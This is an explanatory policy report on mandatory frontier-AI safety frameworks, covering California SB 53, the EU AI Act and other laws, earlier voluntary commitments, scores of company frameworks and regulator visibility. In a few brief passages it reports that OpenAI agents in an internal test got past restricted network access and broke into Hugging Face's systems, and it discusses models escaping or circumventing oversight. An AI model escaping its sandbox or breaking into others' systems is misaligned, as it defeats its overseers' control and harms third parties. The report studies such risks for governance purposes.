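# Effects of mandatory safety frameworks on frontier AI developers' preparedness and on what regulators can see

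## What the laws ask for and how an effect would show

A mandatory safety framework is a plan that an artificial intelligence (AI) company must by law write and follow to keep its most powerful models from causing disasters. The laws apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that train general-purpose AI models (the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) with more computing power than a legal threshold. Such laws are in force in the European Union, California and South Korea, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. Supporters expect companies to become better at preventing severe harm and governments to learn more about what happens inside those companies, while critics expect the laws to create a lot of paperwork.

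New York and Illinois adopted most of the wording of California's law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. Under that law, a frontier model is one whose training, including later rounds of adjustment, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous calendar year. Their frameworks must deal with "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only three ways a model could contribute: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

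### A threshold and its safeguard

Most safety frameworks work through capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. For example, an invented company called Halden has a threshold for biology. Halden gives volunteers with no laboratory training a planning exercise about a harmless microbe, lets them use the model, and compares their scores with those of graduate students working without it. If the volunteers match the students, the model has reached the threshold. Halden then may not release the model or use it widely internally until a second program screens every exchange about dangerous microbes. It must also move the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could copy) to machines that only a few named employees can reach.

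Suppose the students score 60 percent and the volunteers 57. Someone has to decide whether that is close enough, probably in the week before a planned release, and a useful framework specifies in advance who that person is.

Halden also chose to measure the model against graduate students. If it had chosen professors, the same model would have passed by a wide margin. SB 53 lets a large developer set its own thresholds, but requires it to describe how it defines and tests them, how it applies safeguards, and how it reviews both before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house.

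### Companies write the rules they must follow

The AI laws require firms to make and follow their own risk plans, an approach scholars call management-based regulation. To make factories safer, a government can prescribe equipment, such as a particular valve on every boiler, or set a result, such as a limit on emissions, and let firms decide how to meet it. Neither method works well for frontier AI, because nobody has a settled list of safeguards to prescribe and regulators cannot wait for catastrophes to occur before judging results.

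Under the American state laws, a developer writes a framework that covers a list of topics, publishes it with some passages blacked out, and must then comply with it. With each new model, it publishes a summary of its risk assessments. It reports critical safety incidents to a state office and regularly sends the same office summaries of the risks from internal deployment, which is the company's own use of its models, including models it never releases. The developer may rewrite its framework without anyone's approval, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It violates the law if it breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

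The design also appears outside state law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and finds the same core in all of them: a framework, its publication in some form, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The EU AI Act states its duties broadly and leaves the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires a risk management programme and an incident response system. According to Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, developers must file documentation of both with the science ministry and report safety incidents within 24 hours, though much of the detail comes from non-binding guidelines.

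| Law | Whom it binds | From when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose AI models; heaviest duties from 10²⁵ operations | August 2, 2025; enforceable since August 2, 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; heaviest duties above $500 million revenue | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
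| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds as California | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Developers of state-of-the-art models from 10²⁶ operations that could widely affect life, safety or rights | January 22, 2026 | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

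For a company with $10 billion in yearly turnover, the European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine of up to $300 million, while California's law allows at most $1 million per violation. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that an earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have allowed fines of up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

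The laws' start dates limit what anyone can know so far about their effects. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, so it has had less than a year to work. The New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect, going by the dates in Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. In South Korea, the ministry has put off most investigations and fines for at least a year, with exceptions for cases such as loss of life, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

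### Signs of an effect

Preparedness is a developer's actual ability to foresee, prevent, detect and stop severe harm from its models, as distinct from what its documents say. No instrument measures it directly, but some things that an outsider could in principle observe go along with it:

- The staff and computing power that the company spends on safeguards, as a share of its total. Money is harder to fake than prose, though a company can spend it badly.
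- The time from the start of an incident until the company notices it, and from then until the company stops it.
- Whether the safeguard was ready when a model reached the threshold, or whether the company moved the threshold.
- Whether a risk assessment has ever delayed a release or narrowed it. A process that never changes a decision may mean that every model was safe, but that explanation wears thin after a few years.
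- How well the safeguards hold when skilled outsiders attack them.

Published frameworks, and the scores outsiders compute from them, are weaker evidence than any of these. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale biological or cyber attacks. If all seven report such tests once a law requires it, part of the increase will reflect more disclosure rather than more testing.

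Regulator visibility is how much a public authority knows about a developer's models, risks and incidents, and how early and reliably it knows it. The plainest sign is whether the authority learns of an incident before the press does. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news site Yicai, reports a complaint by Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the AI Act in the European Parliament, that the EU found out from a company blog post. A legislator would not necessarily know of a confidential notice to regulators, so his complaint doesn't prove that they had no earlier warning. Other signs are whether the authority hears about models still in internal deployment, whether it can check a developer's account for itself, and whether its staff know enough to ask follow-up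 questions.

Preparedness and visibility to regulators do not always go together. A company can be careful without telling the state anything, or send accurate quarterly summaries of its poor safeguards.

### Why binding duties might help

The case for the laws starts from the fact that developers know what their models can do and what has recently gone wrong, while governments mostly don't. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Newsom requested in the month of the veto, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and recommended "trust but verify". On this view, a state should draw on the companies' expertise, since it has little of its own, but should also be able to check their claims. Management-based regulation fits this advice fairly closely, at least the part about drawing on the companies' expertise.

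Competition is another reason to make safety frameworks mandatory. If Halden holds a model back for two months to build its biology filter and a rival does not, the rival gets the customers, and Halden's managers will weigh that loss when they next consider a delay. A duty that binds both companies removes some of this disadvantage. But the state laws require only that each company have thresholds, and let the company decide where to set them. Halden's rival can comply while being less cautious, so the laws reduce the temptation to cut corners but don't eliminate it.

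The argument from checking seems stronger. A company can quietly drop a voluntary promise, but under these laws a state attorney general can compare the company's conduct with its framework, and SB 53 protects employees who work on catastrophic risk if they report a violation. The legislatures also wanted uniformity. Both SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contain a finding that the major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them provide consistent and sufficient information.

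### Paperwork and secrecy

Management-based regulation may encourage compliance theatre, which is activity that satisfies a rule on paper but leaves the underlying risk unchanged. For example, Halden could replace its biology test with a promise of "appropriate safeguards where warranted", which is too vague for a court to find that the company had broken it. The penalty for breaking one's own framework adds to this incentive, because a precise promise is easier to sue over.

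Defenders can reply that vagueness is visible once every large developer has to publish on the same list of topics. Anyone can then compare Halden's empty sentence with a rival's detailed test, and Halden's safety staff can cite the law when they ask for time or computing power. The strength of this reply depends on whether anybody with power reads the documents and acts on them. In California, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties. In Europe, the duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, wrote that the first months of enforcement would help determine whether the duties remain "obligations on paper". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that rates companies' risk management, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

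The other main objection is that the laws require too little disclosure. Under SB 53, a developer may redact whatever it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must keep the unredacted text for five years, but no clause requires it to send that text to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state agency that receives the reports. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the yearly summary of them will be anonymized and aggregated. A developer must report most types of incident only once harm has occurred. Under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that one chamber sent to the other, even the state would receive only a redacted copy of an outside auditor's report.

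There are good reasons to keep some of this from the public. A full account of Halden's biology filter would help people who want to get around it, and a company that expects its incident report to appear in the newspapers will write a shorter one. These reasons are much weaker for keeping information from the regulator, and the EU has gone further in giving its regulator access. Its AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can demand documents and obtain access to a model to evaluate it (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

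### Why cause is hard to establish

Suppose the signs improve. It would still be difficult to credit the laws.

There are very few companies to study. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above California's computing threshold in May 2026, made by OpenAI and xAI, and around fifteen more that exceed only the EU's lower threshold. Companies seldom publish how much computing they used to train a model, so the count may well be low. A projection on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, puts about 30 models above California's threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, but many of them will come from the same few firms.

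There is no control group for measuring the laws' effects. The state laws cover any developer whose models people in the state can use, which in practice means every major developer. Meta did not sign the EU Code, but it is a poor comparison because the AI Act binds it anyway and a company that declines to sign probably differs from the signatories in other ways. Firms below the revenue threshold are also poor comparisons because they are smaller and usually train weaker models.

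The frameworks also came before the laws. Twenty companies had signed voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and CSIS observes that the bills passed were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice. When a law requires what the leading companies already do, they can comply fully without the law having any effect. Influence also ran from developers to lawmakers, as when Anthropic wrote a proposed transparency framework expressly to inform legislators.

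Companies also act before laws take effect. On the day in May 2026 when the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to match the three state laws, two of which were not yet in force. A study comparing OpenAI before and after January 1, 2027 would count that document in the "before" period, even though it might be an effect of the laws. It might also be a repackaging of work that OpenAI would have done anyway, and the release date alone is not enough to determine which.

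Developers also faced other pressures in 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, the U.S. government then made new agreements to test models before release, issued an order in June setting up a voluntary scheme for such access, and issued an export control directive that barred non-U.S. citizens from two Anthropic models. Any of these could have led a developer to spend more on safeguards.

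The effect on what regulators can see is easier to trace than the effect on preparedness. A company has little reason to send a state emergency office confidential summaries of its internal risks unless a law requires it, so if OES holds such summaries, SB 53 is very likely the cause. The best evidence of an effect on preparedness would be an internal company record in which someone cites the legal duty as the reason for a delay or a new safeguard. Without such a record, the best evidence would come from the developers that did least before 2025. The leading developers already had frameworks, so a law that mostly copies what they were doing should change the other developers first.

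## Voluntary safety frameworks before the laws

By March 2025, before any of the laws took effect, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had introduced the idea in 2023, and the first framework appeared that September. Companies also made promises to governments at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Any effect of the laws must therefore be measured against what those companies were already writing, doing and telling governments.

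### The White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The signatories promised to test their own models for dangerous behavior by attacking them (red-teaming), to share information about risks with governments and one another, to guard unreleased model weights, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-made content, report publicly on what their models can do, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change. The commitments were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues. The White House did not set up a way to monitor compliance.

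*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each of the 16 companies on evidence it had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every item separately, agreed about three quarters of the time, and settled the rest with their co-authors. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 percent and Google at 76.7 percent. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored 13.3 percent.

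Companies scored lowest on securing model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the paper gives the average as both 17 percent and 22.9 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government.

A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that guards its weights well could still score zero if it sensibly keeps its methods private. Some of the high scores also mean little. Of the 14 companies that got full marks for labeling AI-made audio and images, several got them because they don't make any.

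### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 came closer to what the laws now require. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks that specify which severe risks they would treat as intolerable. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, they also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risks below the frameworks' thresholds. The frameworks were due before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

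The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, found that ten of the sixteen signatories had not publicly fulfilled every component of their commitments by February 10. It gave six of them an F, and its highest grade was a B- for Anthropic. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites the same tracker and classifies four of the ten as partly compliant and six as falling short.

Four more companies joined after Seoul. Late in 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. DeepSeek and Alibaba had never signed.

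It's hard to say how much difference the Seoul summit commitments made. Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks before the summit, and OpenAI cited the one it had adopted in 2023 when it described how it was meeting the commitments.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was late and then released a model without the expected report. It published a draft framework in February 2025 and gave itself until May 10 to finish it, a date it missed, according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. In July it released its Grok 4 model without a system card, the safety report that leading developers usually publish with a new model. Fortune (2025) noted that xAI had not signed the White House commitments but had promised in Seoul to disclose what its models could do. The final framework of xAI (2025) bears the date August 20.

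That framework also left out the draft's specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4's results on tests of hacking ability exceeded. The omission is hard to explain as routine editing. xAI faced no penalty for any of this because none existed. The final version came 18 days after the EU's duties began to apply, so the law may have contributed to xAI finishing it.

### What the frameworks contained

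The comparison of old and final thresholds comes from *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of what companies had promised before California's law took effect. The researchers, from the ratings group SaferAI, graded all twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them (which includes setting thresholds), treating them with safeguards, and governance (who decides and who checks).

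Each criterion has a checklist. For example, one covers whether the framework states the most risk the company will accept in each area, which it can do by describing a scenario. A framework scores 0 percent on a criterion it never mentions, 25 if its coverage is partial and has few details, 50 if the coverage is decent but has important gaps, and 100 if it could hardly be better. Scores of 10, 75 and 90 are also possible. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed all of it for consistency. The scores below are from the revised 2026 version.

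| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
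| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Best practices combined | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

The scores are low partly because the researchers chose an aspirational standard from industries that have had decades to develop theirs. The last row is more informative. A company that copied the best existing passage on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, while the typical framework scored 18. Some company had already written each of those passages, so ignorance of what to write doesn't explain the gap.

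The gap is widest in governance, where companies could adopt the risk committees and internal auditors that banks use. In analysis and evaluation, even the combined best practices reach only 39 percent, and the methods needed to score higher may not exist yet.

Some gaps were nearly universal. No company stated what probability of disaster it would accept. OpenAI, for instance, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no acceptable probability. No company had a real process for finding kinds of risk not already on its list. None set a numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which users may bypass them. Most lacked a clear, binding commitment to halt development if safeguards fell short, and the four best scored only 50 percent on this. Measures against loss of control had a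 median score of 6 percent. All twelve companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write their findings without interference.

Eight of the twelve frameworks scored 10 percent or less for numerical thresholds, and many relied on phrases like "meaningful uplift", which means significant help from a model to an attacker. The biology threshold of the invented company Halden would be unusually exact by comparison.

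Stelling and colleagues also found that two companies had loosened their language. Google DeepMind's second framework gave a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous speed-up, but its third, in September 2025, dropped the number. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places. (Four companies later weakened or dropped promises to pause development, according to reviewers cited in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).) Wording was therefore becoming vaguer before California could fine anyone for breaking a precise promise, which makes it harder to attribute later vagueness to the law.

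Both scoring studies measure documents and promises, and neither tests a safeguard in use. A framework can earn full credit for having thresholds that the company has set far too high, or for describing a process that nobody follows. The ranking also depends on what the scorers grade. Meta finished a point ahead of Google DeepMind in this ranking, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5. G42's third place deserves some caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

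On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belonged to a company outside the five that the researchers consider the leaders in model capability. The leaders might be able to learn from those companies. But a company whose models are not yet dangerous can also promise a great deal without giving up much. If so, a good score is weak evidence of preparedness, and a score that falls after a law makes promises binding could mean that lawyers worded the promises more cautiously, rather than that engineers became less careful.

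### What governments could see

Governments could read the published frameworks and system cards, but they needed a company's consent to see more. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not provided that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

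In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024 that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly, so Wang and colleagues gave them the point for sharing information with government. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to let the same body, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), review their models before release.

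Direct testing can give a government better information than a written summary. A tester with access to a model can try things the company didn't think of, whereas SB 53 gives California's OES only the company's own account. But testing before release reveals little about what happens earlier in development, and none of these agreements gave a government a legal right to be told about incidents. A few companies volunteered more in their frameworks. Anthropic, for example, promised to notify a US government entity if a model needed more protection than the company's second level provides. But seven of the twelve frameworks scored 25 percent or less on sharing information with governments and other companies.

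In June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect, President Trump expanded the voluntary approach with an executive order that gave federal agencies 60 days to design a testing scheme. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes how it works. A developer may submit a model, and the agencies measure its hacking ability with a classified benchmark. If the model scores above a threshold, it becomes a "covered frontier model", and the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it. The government also helps choose those partners.

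The National Security Agency sets the threshold in consultation with other officials. An early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, and a later draft allowed 90 days. The signed order rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, in a passage quoted in Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). On the day of the signing, OpenAI called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models by CAISI, along with independent audits. The Decoder pointed out that such a rule would also favor large, well-funded companies.

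The White House finalized its scheme for voluntary tests of AI models' hacking abilities by early August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had still not published the scheme in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News).

The scheme could give the agencies involved a close but narrow look at a dangerous model. The benchmark covers hacking but not biological weapons, and the 30-day period is tied to release, so it never starts for a model that a company only deploys internally. If federal officials learn of a model's hacking ability early in 2027, it may be because of the executive order rather than SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

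### What was left for the laws to change

OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all had safety frameworks before 2026, so counting frameworks before and after SB 53 would show almost no effect. The EU's lower threshold could widen coverage more by bringing in a company such as Mistral, which signed the Seoul commitments but then published no framework.

The laws could also change what frameworks contain. In its December 2025 comparison, METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Naver, Cohere and Nvidia, whose frameworks had no thresholds, would have to add them under SB 53 if they trained models big enough for the law to apply. But the law sets no minimum standard for most of the topics it lists, so a framework that SaferAI scored very poorly could probably still comply.

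There is more room to improve how well companies keep their promises. When xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, watchdogs and journalists could only complain. Today, a large developer that left out its summary of risk assessments would be violating California law. The duty to report incidents and the risks of internal deployment is an even bigger change, because governments previously learned of these only if a company chose to tell them.

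## California's SB 53 in its first year

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. Its most novel requirement, that developers regularly summarize the risks from internal deployment, is the hardest part of the law for outsiders to judge because the summaries are confidential.

### What a large developer must do

The central duty is to write, publish and follow a framework. The statute, as AGORA reproduces it, lists ten topics. Three of them are the capability thresholds, the safeguards tied to them, and the review of both before a release or extensive internal use. The developer must also describe how it:

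- draws on national and international standards and on industry best practice
- uses outside parties to assess risks and safeguards
- decides when to update the framework, and when a modified model needs a new report
- protects unreleased model weights from theft and tampering
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- makes sure, through internal governance, that its staff carry all this out
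- manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight

A developer only has to describe its approach to each topic. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), its analysis for a September 11, 2025 hearing, that developers must explain "whether and how" they assess and manage these risks. A developer could presumably write that it uses no outside testers and still comply on that topic.

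Once Halden has made a promise in its framework, however, breaking it is a violation. The first public accusation of this kind concerned OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model. Halden must also review the framework every year, and it has 30 days after making a material change to publish and justify it. Halden could therefore loosen its biology threshold on a Monday, release a model under the looser version that Wednesday, and publish the change and its reasons almost four weeks later. A court might not accept this, but the law doesn't specify when a new version takes effect. The law also doesn't require the reasons to be good, though having to write them down makes it harder for Halden to weaken its commitments unnoticed.

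When a frontier developer of any size releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report. Giving outsiders access to a model mainly for testing does not count as a release.

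These reports do not cover models that a developer uses only internally. A large developer must instead send OES "a summary of any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The law does not specify how long or detailed the summary must be. It also does not specify how often a developer must assess this risk, so one that rarely does might have little to send.

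The ban on materially false or misleading statements extends beyond the framework to anything a frontier developer says about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, which would include an interview or a blog post. For large developers, it also covers statements about whether they follow their own framework. Only large developers face civil penalties. A smaller company with $400 million in revenue and a model above the computing threshold must still publish its basic report, report incidents and avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the attorney general cannot seek the law's $1 million penalty if it fails to do so.

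### Who can blow the whistle

A state that receives only summaries depends heavily on employees to tell it when a summary is wrong. SB 53's main protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for reporting that it has broken the law, or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies to reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority, their managers, or a colleague with authority to investigate, but not to reports made to OES or the press.

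An employee who sues over punishment for such a report has to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have imposed the same punishment without the report. An employee who wins can recover lawyers' fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except those accused in a report.

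SB 53 gives less protection to whistleblowers outside the safety team. It leaves in place California's older whistleblower law, which protects employees in any job who report a violation, so an engineer who reports that Halden broke its framework still has some protection. An engineer who sees a dangerous model but no broken rule is in a weaker position, because SB 53's special protection for reporting danger does not extend to employees outside the safety team.

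Amendments made shortly before SB 53 passed removed contractors from its whistleblower protections. The committee's analysis notes that this leaves out hired red-teamers and auditors, who are quite likely to be the first to see that a safeguard doesn't work. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes the amendments on similar grounds. "Illusion" seems too strong for members of a company's safety team, who gained real advantages in court, but it is fair for contractors. Business groups opposed the protections, arguing that existing law already covered AI workers and that one industry did not need its own rules.

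### What the legislature took out

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, also wrote SB 53. The state Senate passed an early version by 37 votes to 0. Industry opposition continued, and amendments dated September 5, 2025 narrowed the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes, of which these matter most here:

| Provision | Earlier version | Final version |
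|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments for internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to OES |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Employees only |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold for the heaviest duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Critical safety incidents | Some types counted without harm | Most types count only if harm results |
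| Updating who the law covers | Attorney general could issue rules | Department of Technology advises the legislature |

The amendments also added the exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations still wanted more changes. In a joint letter, they called quarterly reports to OES unnecessary and warned that hackers or foreign governments might steal them. They also asked that companies get 60 days to fix a violation before facing a penalty. Anthropic supported the bill, arguing in part that it would keep competition from eroding safety programs.

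Removing the audits probably reduced what regulators can see more than any other change. The state still gets a summary of the internal-use assessments that the legislature moved out of public view, but it has no independent check on whether that summary, or anything else a developer says, is accurate. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes an earlier warning from the experts Newsom had asked for advice, who found that "Transparency alone is insufficient" and that validating companies' claims takes independent verification. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required outside audits and let the attorney general request unredacted copies of a developer's records.

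In February 2026, Wiener predicted that audit requirements could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The law had been in force for about a month, and he thought it was too soon to judge whether it worked.

### What the companies published

The best-known American developers already had frameworks, so the important question is whether the documents they wrote for SB 53 contain anything new.

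Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and it sorts models into tiers by their capabilities in each area. It also covers protecting model weights and responding to incidents. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that much of the content "reflects an evolution of practices we've followed for years", and it didn't name any safeguard that it had adopted because of the law.

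OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026, almost five months after SB 53's duty began. The delay alone does not establish a violation, because OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework was already public and SB 53 does not require a separate document. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the new document applied the relevant parts of that framework.

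OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out three tiers of ability each for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. For example, a model reaches the second weapons tier if it can give someone with a basic technical background meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do with 2021 tools. Fixing the year is sensible because if OpenAI compared each model with the previous year's chatbots, every model could look like a small improvement even if the series as a whole had improved greatly.

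OpenAI also treats the result of one round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its capabilities. It has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold when it could not rule that out.

Some of the document goes beyond what OpenAI had written before. Its definition of severe harm now includes SB 53's figures for deaths and damage, which are far lower than those in the Preparedness Framework. In principle the definition now covers much smaller disasters, though OpenAI doesn't explain whether the lower figures change any test. The document also adds harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which SB 53 doesn't cover and which presumably comes from the EU Code. OpenAI describes its work on that risk as "exploratory" and sets no tiers for it.

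Other additions are administrative. OpenAI promises to assess the framework every year, to publish a log of material changes within 30 days, and to make named subsidiaries responsible for complying in the United States and Europe. Its legal department oversees updates. These commitments might help, since somebody now has to check each year whether the framework is adequate, but they are not new safeguards. Most of the safeguards that OpenAI lists, such as encrypting weights and monitoring how people use a released model, are of a kind that leading developers had described for years, and OpenAI doesn't identify any as a response to the law.

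Listing a safeguard also doesn't guarantee that it works. OpenAI wrote in May that it runs models in closed environments with restricted outgoing connections by default. Within weeks, AI agents in one of its internal tests found a way onto the internet, and they then broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI's framework also seems narrower than the law on internal deployment. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI applies its process to internal models only "in some cases", and only to the circumvention risk. The process therefore doesn't cover, for example, an employee who misuses an unreleased model to plan a cyberattack, though OpenAI's security measures may. The law may allow this omission, because it requires a description and sets no standard.

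Anthropic and OpenAI have kept their voluntary policies, the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework, separate from their new legal frameworks. Anthropic describes its voluntary policy as setting out best practice even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law. A decent argument for the split is that a company can aim higher in a document that nobody can sue over. But SB 53 penalizes a developer for breaking its "frontier AI framework", and the companies have now designated which document that is. Halden could put its exact biology test in the voluntary policy and "appropriate safeguards" in the legal one. If it then skipped the test, it would argue that it had broken no enforceable promise.

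That argument might fail because the law defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the attorney general could try to argue that the voluntary policy counts as one. The ban on false statements would also apply if Halden had misled people about what it was doing. Still, Anthropic claimed in its announcement that the law stops companies from quietly abandoning their commitments, which is clearly true only of commitments in the compliance document.

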